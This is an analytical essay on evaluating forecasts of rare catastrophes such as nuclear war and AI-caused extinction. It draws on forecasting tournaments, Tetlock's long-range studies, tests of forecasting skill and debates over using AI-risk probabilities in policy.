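A crowd's forecast makes it possible to compare two forecasts of a rare event without waiting for the outcome. In the earlier example, one forecaster put the chance of nuclear war at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent, and it would take about 330 years without a war to favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If the crowd's forecast is 0.2 percent, the 0.1 percent forecast is closer and scores better now. The 1 percent forecast scores better once the crowd's forecast passes 0.55 percent under squared distance, or about 0.39 percent under an expected log score. Between those two numbers, the two scores favor different forecasters.

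The scores then depend on whether the crowd is right about nuclear war. If a rare event recurs, an evaluator can check the crowd's accuracy, but detecting that it says 1 percent when the true probability is half that takes many occurrences, just as it does for a single forecaster. Once a crowd has proved accurate on earthquakes, though, it can help score any number of earthquake forecasters. For a one-off event, the evaluator has nothing to check the crowd against.

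The choice of crowd can also decide the result. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.25 percent on average and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. Someone who says 0.25 percent would get a perfect distance score against the superforecasters and a poor one against the experts.

Small probabilities also weaken the incentive to be accurate. Suppose a tournament pays 100 dollars minus 100 times the squared distance between a forecast and the other team's median, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If that median is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who says 1 percent loses less than a cent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log-based scores, which are more sensitive to such differences. Some intersubjective measures miss these differences entirely. One that Atanasov and Himmelstein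 describe counts how often a forecaster is on the same side of 50 percent as everyone else, so forecasts of 0.1 and 40 percent count as full agreement.

### The replies to these objections

The 2022 report concedes that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. It calls intersubjective scores a silver standard, to be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that can be measured. It proposes asking forecasters to predict both each distant event and the other team's median forecast, so that they get some feedback within days even though the event may take decades to resolve.

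Forecasters may also adjust their answers because they expect the other team to be biased. Karger and colleagues reply that this doesn't help them if both teams consist of people with strong records. That reply depends on such people being unbiased on the question at hand, and their records are mostly about ordinary events. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15 percent on average. Astral Codex Ten notes that the problem gets worse with weak forecasters, because strong forecasters will correctly predict the weak ones' answers and give the same answers themselves.

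A similar problem arises with private information. A forecaster who has read a revealing article in a language few others know has an incentive to ignore it, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a solution. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. But if each has a 1 percent chance, all 50 miss it 61 percent of the time. Even if someone finds it, they still have to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Often, only a few people have the information that could make a forecast of a one-off event better than the crowd's.

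Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who value their reputations, making them contribute visibly to team discussions, and having judges rate their explanations. To discourage collusion, they suggest using more than two teams, keeping the teams anonymous, and scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this would stop a determined cheater but notes that other tournaments have the same weakness and mostly work anyway.

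The strongest argument for using reciprocal scoring on distant events, as a later tournament on long-run risks did, is that it may keep forecasters motivated. People who won't learn for 20 years whether they were right may not feel accountable for their answers, but they probably will if they hear tomorrow how well they predicted the other team's forecasts. The 2022 report therefore projects that reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon grows, though it notes that nobody yet knows how fast accuracy fades. It suggests a test that would take only a year or two, checking how well teams that predict each other in 2022 anticipate forecasts scored on outcomes in 2023 and 2024.

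## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare ones

Comparing forecasters with a crowd gives quick scores, but for a one-off event nobody can check whether the crowd is right. An evaluator can instead judge forecasters by a proxy, something measurable now that stands in for accuracy on the question of interest. Examples include their record on short-run questions, a test of reasoning, or their answers about events that have already happened. A proxy helps only if people who do well on it also do well on the question itself.

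### Reliability and transfer

A proxy can fail because it measures skill too noisily, or because the skill it measures doesn't help with the target question. Statisticians describe the noise with reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same people. Reliability is near 1 if the same people do well on both and near 0 if the measurements mostly reflect luck.

Atanasov and Himmelstein split the questions answered by each of 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers into two random halves of about 21 questions each. The volunteers' accuracy scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. Separating two similar forecasters still takes hundreds of questions, but these volunteers ranged from excellent to poor, and even a short record roughly sorts such a group. The correlation is weaker over time. Forecasters' ranks in consecutive seasons had a correlation of about 0.4, and for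 traders in the project's prediction markets it was about 0.2.

Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker than they are. If accuracy is noisy and the other quantity is measured without error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

Transfer is harder to check because it requires outcomes for both ordinary and rare questions. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts provides some evidence for ordinary events. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on longer-term ones, and that calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. So skill carried over to some extent, and noise in the scores probably hid part of the relationship.

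An adjustment that improves forecasts of ordinary events can make forecasts of rare ones worse. The Good Judgment Project's formula for merging forecasts usually pushed the crowd's average toward 0 or 1. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 1 percent into about 0.01 percent. If 1 percent was correct, the adjusted forecast is a hundred times too low, but the expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0001. In a tournament without rare events, the formula would score well and the problem would never show up.

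### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to compare people's short-run accuracy with their views on distant catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers. Participants worked through four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute used reciprocal scoring for questions too distant to resolve.

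By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

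Although the two groups tied, their accuracy differed by topic. Both underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts were further off on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The tie therefore depended on the mix of questions, since more questions about AI would have favored the experts and more about climate technology would have favored the superforecasters.

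Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

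Accuracy on ordinary questions can be a badly misleading proxy for accuracy on rare ones. The no-change rule did at least as well as the typical superforecaster on the resolved questions, but it would predict no nuclear war and no engineered pandemic in any year, however dangerous the world became. Its good score doesn't show that these risks are zero. A person who usually expects things to stay the same would also score well on the resolved questions.

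### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute hoped that the more accurate participants would have distinctive views on long-run risks. It divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Nobody has published the reliability of the 38-question scores, but it may well be much lower than the Good Judgment Project's 0.74. Most participants were already skilled, so their skill varied less, and many questions concerned the same few trends. If the reliability was 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. The table shows how often a study of 169 people would find such a correlation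 statistically significant.

| Reliability of the accuracy scores | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.3 | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 92% |

With a reliability of 0.3, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than four times in ten. Noise in the long-run estimates would make it miss more often. A strong relationship is harder to reconcile with the data, because a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.33 at the same reliability, and a study of this size would almost always detect that.

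The result also doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over to longer-run questions. The correlation could be zero even if skill carried over perfectly to questions about 2100, because the accurate forecasters might be divided about the risks in the same way as everyone else. Testing this requires outcomes on the longer-run questions, and the next group resolves in 2030. Even then, the institute can only learn whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

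A more basic obstacle is that people who disagree about the distant future may agree about the near one. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. If two people give the same answers to every question that resolves by 2025, their scores will be identical and can't show whose estimate for 2100 is better. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may search more freely for evidence that supports their views when there is less risk that an outcome will embarrass them.

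### Forecasts over 25 years

Old forecasts of distant events could test whether accuracy lasts, but most are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that forecasts are often too vague, and usually more so over long horizons. However, Tetlock asked some precise questions decades ago whose answers became known in 2022.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts by specialists with those of highly educated generalists. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 for the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, with a test explosion as proof. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Each person spent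 about a minute on each country. Fifteen of the 47 specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border conflicts. The paper also compares their forecasts with two rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the frequency that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
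|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Specialists and generalists both beat the actual frequency on borders at every horizon, but the specialists were no better than the generalists. On nuclear weapons, neither group beat the rules over five years. Both did over 10 and 25 years, and the specialists did much better than the generalists. The specialists' area under the ROC curve, the chance of ranking a country that went nuclear above one that didn't, fell from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

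Expertise helped with forecasting nuclear programs but not border changes. A likely reason, proposed by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that nuclear programs follow regular steps while borders change in many different ways. Skill at forecasting one kind of slow change may therefore not carry over to another.

The nuclear result is also less certain than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests, because the test treated 126 combinations of country, year of asking and horizon as separate cases. A country went nuclear in only ten of them. Those ten came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, with five from Pakistan alone. India and Pakistan also tested their weapons in the same year, Pakistan in response to India.

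The likelihood ratio gives a more cautious comparison. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues' reply to commentators, lists each group's average 25-year forecasts. The specialists gave the three new nuclear powers probabilities of 71 to 75 percent, and the generalists gave them 51 to 54 percent. If each country counts once, the specialists' averages made the actual outcomes about 6.5 times as probable as the generalists' did, which is decent evidence but well short of 20 to 1.

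The result also depends on how history went. The specialists gave Iran a 52 percent chance of going nuclear, and it didn't. If it had, their advantage would have grown to about 8 to 1. But if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, the two groups would have been about even. This assumes Libya received the average forecast for the countries the reply doesn't list separately. The 2023 paper found that the specialists would have kept most of their lead under the Brier score in that scenario, but according to the reply, their edge would have vanished fast.

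Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance. They wanted changes that happen in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years, which are less common than the events in the IARPA tournaments but still far more common than one in a thousand. Participants also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of answers were zero. That scale can't distinguish a forecaster who thinks an event has a 0.1 percent chance from one who thinks it has a 4 percent chance.

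The 1997 group also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. The nuclear specialists gave lower probabilities than the generalists, 5 percent against 13 over 10 years and 11 percent against 18 over 25 years, so they scored better when no weapon was used. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. But their forecasts for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as the generalists', so trusting the specialists completely because of their record would hardly change the estimate for the coming decades.

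### Tests and personal traits

One advantage of tests and questionnaires is that an organizer can use them before anyone makes a forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected correlations between such measures and accuracy from 16 papers. The median strength of these correlations, excluding those for past accuracy, was 0.20. They then compared many measures in the Good Judgment Project's data. The table shows how strongly each measure was related to accuracy, ignoring the direction of the relationship. For measures taken from people's forecasts, they calculated accuracy on a separate set of questions.

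| Measure | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Size of the changes people make to their forecasts (smaller is better) | 0.45 |
| How often people change them (more is better) | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning and pattern recognition | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
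| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.27 means the reasoning tests account for about 7 percent of the variation in accuracy. They can help an organizer screen thousands of applicants but are little help in deciding which of two particular people to believe. People rated their own expertise very consistently, but those ratings were useless for predicting accuracy.

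A trait that predicts forecasting skill in one setting may not predict it in another. Tetlock's study of political experts found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea. The correlation was 0.35, and the finding became famous. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein think the measure may still help to identify good experts, but they also suggest that questionnaires lose value once people know which answers look good.

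*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports much stronger results for a newer, one-hour test, which explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. According to a post about the test in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, forecasting skill is related to recognizing and extending patterns, reasoning about probabilities and applying rules for making decisions. The post adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

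If that result holds up, an hour's test could replace months of tournament questions. But the researchers validated the test against forecasts they could score, so its value for rare events depends on how well accuracy on those questions carries over. Suppose skill on ordinary events has a correlation of 0.3 with skill on rare ones, and the test captures nothing else that matters for rare events. The test's correlation with skill on rare events would then be 0.87 × 0.3, or 0.26. Even a perfect test of ordinary forecasting would raise this only to 0.3.

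### Questions about the past

One way to find enough rare events is to ask about the past, which contains plenty of wars, coups and epidemics. In a backtest, a forecaster uses only the information available at some earlier date, and the evaluator scores the answer immediately. Statistical models suit this approach because researchers can fit them to data up to 1990 and test them on later years. People are harder to test because they remember what happened.

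Language models are also hard to test on rare events. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) notes that earlier researchers tested models on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. This keeps the answers out of the training data but leaves few rare events to test on. If an event happens in 1 percent of 190 countries each year, a model whose training data ended a year ago can be tested on only about two cases. Every new model has more recent training data, so the set of usable questions also keeps changing.

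Evaluators can't make a test fair by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this and measured a 52 percent gap in Brier score when models had to pretend that they didn't know the answers. Models that search the web have another source of leaks, because a search for old articles can return pages that were updated later. *AIA Forecaster* reports leaked information in 1.65 percent of its system's search results.

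A few leaked outcomes can decide a comparison about rare events. Suppose an event happens in 10 of 1,000 past cases, and a model correctly says 1 percent every time. Its average Brier score is 0.0099. If the model remembers just two of the ten events and says 99 percent for those, its score improves by about 0.002. That is about twenty times the expected gain from saying 1 percent instead of 2 percent, which is only 0.0001. Leaks are also most likely in the cases that affect the score most, because people write far more about wars that happened than about wars that didn't.

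The choice of past questions can introduce bias even when no information about the outcomes leaks to the forecasters. Someone writing questions today about 2022 will naturally ask whether Russia would invade Ukraine, but may not ask about the many invasions that never took place. Such a set of questions contains too many disasters and rewards forecasters who expect them. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the same question about every country in every year.

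The safest remedy for leaks, which Epoch AI describes and the benchmark ForecastBench uses, is to ask only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This removes the problem completely, but the evaluator again has to wait for rare events to happen, which a backtest avoids.

### Simulated worlds

Even a perfect backtest can use only one version of history. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. At 5 percent a year, there was a 28 percent chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. They propose testing forecasters on simulations of complex systems, such as battlefields and financial markets, because the true probabilities in a simulation are available.

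An evaluator can run a simulation many times from the same starting point. If a simulated crisis ends in war in about 100 of 10,000 runs, the probability of war in the simulation is 1 percent, give or take about 0.1 of a percentage point. The evaluator can then compare each forecast directly with that probability, rather than with a single outcome that depends on luck. One such crisis is enough to show that a forecaster who said 1 percent was closer than one who said 2 percent. A few dozen different crises could show who is usually closer, without waiting for real wars.

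Simulations give very reliable scores, but skill at forecasting them may not carry over to real events. A simulated war happens as often as the programmer's assumptions imply, so a high score shows that someone understands those assumptions. The assumptions are weakest for rare events, because there are few real cases to base them on. A simulation also can't produce a kind of disaster that its designers didn't include.

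Tetlock and colleagues want to test in simulations whether forecasters can tell systems that return to normal after a shock from systems in which shocks grow and occasionally cause enormous losses. Someone who can't tell them apart in a simulation, with quick feedback, is unlikely to do so in the real world. Success in a simulation would be weaker evidence of real-world skill, because the real world doesn't provide the same feedback.

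### Consistency checks

An evaluator can also check a forecaster's answers for contradictions without knowing any outcomes. The chance of a war within ten years can't be lower than the chance within five, and the chance of a nuclear war can't be higher than the chance of any war. If someone's answers break such a rule, at least one of them must be wrong. The survey software in the conditional trees study used checks of this kind.

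People who avoid contradictions tend to forecast better. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that an 18-item consistency test correlated 0.50 with accuracy on a small set of questions, and a 9-item version correlated 0.39. In another study, forecasters who skipped questions that had no correct answer were more accurate on the rest, with a correlation of 0.46. These correlations come from different studies than the 0.27 for reasoning tests, so it isn't clear that consistency is a better proxy.

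Forecasts over several horizons allow a less strict check. If the yearly risk of an event is constant at f, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. The table uses this formula to calculate the yearly risk implied by the average forecasts of nuclear war from 1997.

| Horizon | Specialists' forecast | Yearly risk it implies | Generalists' forecast | Yearly risk it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
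| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' average forecasts fit a constant risk of about half a percent a year, while the generalists' imply an annual risk that falls as the horizon grows. If the risk stayed constant at the level of the generalists' 10-year forecast, it would reach about 75 percent over a century, but their forecast for the century was 42 percent. Someone could reasonably have thought the late 1990s unusually dangerous, but it seems more likely that the generalists adjusted too little for the longer period, as people often do. The specialists' consistency may also be partly luck, since everyone had to answer in steps of 10 points.

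Tetlock and colleagues argue that the better nuclear forecasters were also more consistent. Their regression gives this only limited support, because expertise was not significantly related to how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31).

Consistency can't show that a forecast is right. Someone who put the yearly risk of nuclear war at 0.05 percent, about a tenth of the specialists' estimate, and calculated 0.5 percent for a decade and 4.9 percent for a century would pass every consistency check that the specialists pass. So would someone who put the risk at zero for every horizon. The 25 years without nuclear war that followed the forecasts favor the 0.05 percent rate over the specialists' rate by only about 1.1 to 1.

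## What this means for judging forecasts of AI risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Estimates also varied widely within each group. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Only a quarter of the superforecasters said 1 percent or more.

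We won't know until 2100 which group was closer, but the same people also forecast how fast AI would improve, and some of those forecasts can already be checked.

### Estimates in 2026

The most quoted estimates of 2026 came from individuals and are far higher than the tournament's. In September, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the risk at one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term".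 Christiano's statement can't be scored because it has no number or date.

Panels give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also publishes the median forecast of four leading language models, described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Both sets of forecasts are for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a broader event than extinction.

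| Forecaster | Event caused by AI | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Extinction | Next few decades | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Alex Turner | Extinction | Ten years | 33% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
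| Four language models, September 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |

People who announce a number in public have usually decided that the risk deserves attention, so the individuals in the table are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The time horizon matters as much as the percentage and is easily lost. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them, and changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to a chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk is steady, 10 percent over ten years is only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. That is still more than ten times the LEAP experts' figure for a less extreme event.

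### What the resolved AI questions show

Four of the tournament's resolved questions were about what AI could do. Three involved the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

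| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. A reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI should then trust the experts almost completely.

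But all four outcomes probably have the same explanation, which is that language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected. A forecaster who missed that would miss on all four questions. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the four questions would count as one, and the evidence for the experts would be only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 1.6 independent questions, which gives roughly 5 to 1. We can't learn the correlation from the tournament, but three of the four outcomes are language models' test scores, so the true ratio is probably much nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

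The experts won this comparison even though their forecasts were bad. Someone who gave all four outcomes a 50 percent chance would have beaten them by about 31 to 1. AI was also the topic on which the experts looked best, but the two groups tied over all 38 resolved questions.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. The conclusion suits Todd, who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but the numbers are easy to check. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 32 percent, higher than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but the two companies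 passed 100 billion in July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, around 2054. In November 2025 the LEAP experts still gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). That is about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same each year. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the seven, with a computer-checked proof.

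The gap between the two groups has since closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming that it comes this century. Superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030. For the end of 2026, superforecasters expected tasks of 3.5 hours and experts 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts on all three questions. So the four resolved questions are evidence about who understood AI better in 2022, but they don't show that AI experts are still ahead.

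### From the pace of AI to the risk of catastrophe

All of this evidence is about the speed of progress, so it bears on the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely.

The LEAP panel has quantified that link. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one.

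Suppose a reader accepts both figures and gives the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance and the slow one 80 percent. The overall risk is 0.2 × 10 plus 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. If new evidence favors the rapid scenario by 3 to 1, its chance rises to 43 percent and the overall risk to 5.4 percent. Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would raise the overall risk only to about 9.5 percent, because it can't exceed the panel's 10 percent figure for the rapid scenario. Evidence about speed can therefore bring the reader's estimate close to 10 percent, but it can't show whether 10 percent is the right figure for that scenario.

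*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters of 2022 also more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 when told to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative arrives by 2070. Four times their original 0.38 percent is about 1.5 percent, still half the experts' estimate without that assumption. Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance, and the rest is about what very capable AI would do.

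*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Checking that increase against outcomes would be impractical. Each year without such an epidemic favors 0.3 over 1.5 percent by about 1.012 to 1, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 250 years.

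*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the evidence may never settle such links, and it contrasts AI with asteroids. Astronomers who start from different assumptions end up with similar estimates of an impact, because routine observations bear directly on the answer. With AI, the essay claims, a worldview in which advanced AI destroys us and one in which it cures our diseases both predict the record so far, which is rapid progress without a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so people keep the opinions they started with.

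The same event can even move people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Someone who worries about control concludes that abilities are advancing faster than safeguards and raises their estimate of risk, while someone else expects the alarm to lead to regulation and lowers theirs. The LEAP participants' written reasons show a similar split, with some expecting early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.

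The essay overstates its case in claiming that a thousand safe years would leave opinions unchanged. A model that puts the risk at 10 percent per decade gives a thousand safe years a chance of less than 0.01 percent, so that record would refute the model. The argument does work for a model in which the danger begins only with some AI that nobody has built yet, because every safe year before that AI exists fits the model. Forecasters who hold this view should therefore say which abilities would mark the start of the danger.

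Quiet years are weak evidence over shorter periods too. In 2023, the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. If the risk is spread evenly, the three years since then favor the skeptics by about 1.01 to 1. If no catastrophe happens before 2100, the whole period will favor them by only 1.25 to 1. Ten quiet years would count more heavily against Turner's one in three, but still by only 1.5 to 1.

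An extinction forecast also can never be scored as correct, because nobody would be left to record the result if it came true. Anyone who checks will find that extinction hasn't happened, so a forecast of zero will have done best under any of the usual scores. Survivors could still score a forecast of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

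In a 2024 essay, published before the tournament's AI questions resolved, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should give such estimates no weight. They accept that risk forecasts may be useful to academics and companies, but argue that officials have to justify costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, to people who could reasonably reject the beliefs behind them. A probability can provide that justification through past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's proven skill, but they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

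Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the missing reference class. An insurer who compares a driver with a different set of past drivers might change the estimated risk by only 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed reference classes as different as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

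Defenders of risk forecasting answer that governments face other dangers without good precedents. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet officials still have to judge whether a crisis might turn nuclear, and they judge better when they state how likely they think each step is. This is a good reason to write down a probability instead of a vague word, but writing it down doesn't make it accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor question the accuracy.

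The second gap is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid that has never struck because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and it doesn't cover loss of control. Governments still have to divide money among asteroids, climate and AI, and a rough estimate of a large risk may help them more than a precise estimate of a tiny one when they are deciding whether to act at all. But when careful people's estimates differ a hundredfold, a rough estimate gives little help in deciding how much to spend.

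Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. They say the record wouldn't persuade anyone, because elections are nothing like alien landings. Defenders reply that some forecasters have records on subjects closer to AI risk, and that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI's progress have shown they misunderstand it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and accept that skill at forecasting milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task. So the two sides differ only over whether it is also evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. The conditional forecasts above suggest that it is weak evidence, for those who accept the link between milestones and catastrophe.

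Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high number can be a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk in the tournament overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be.

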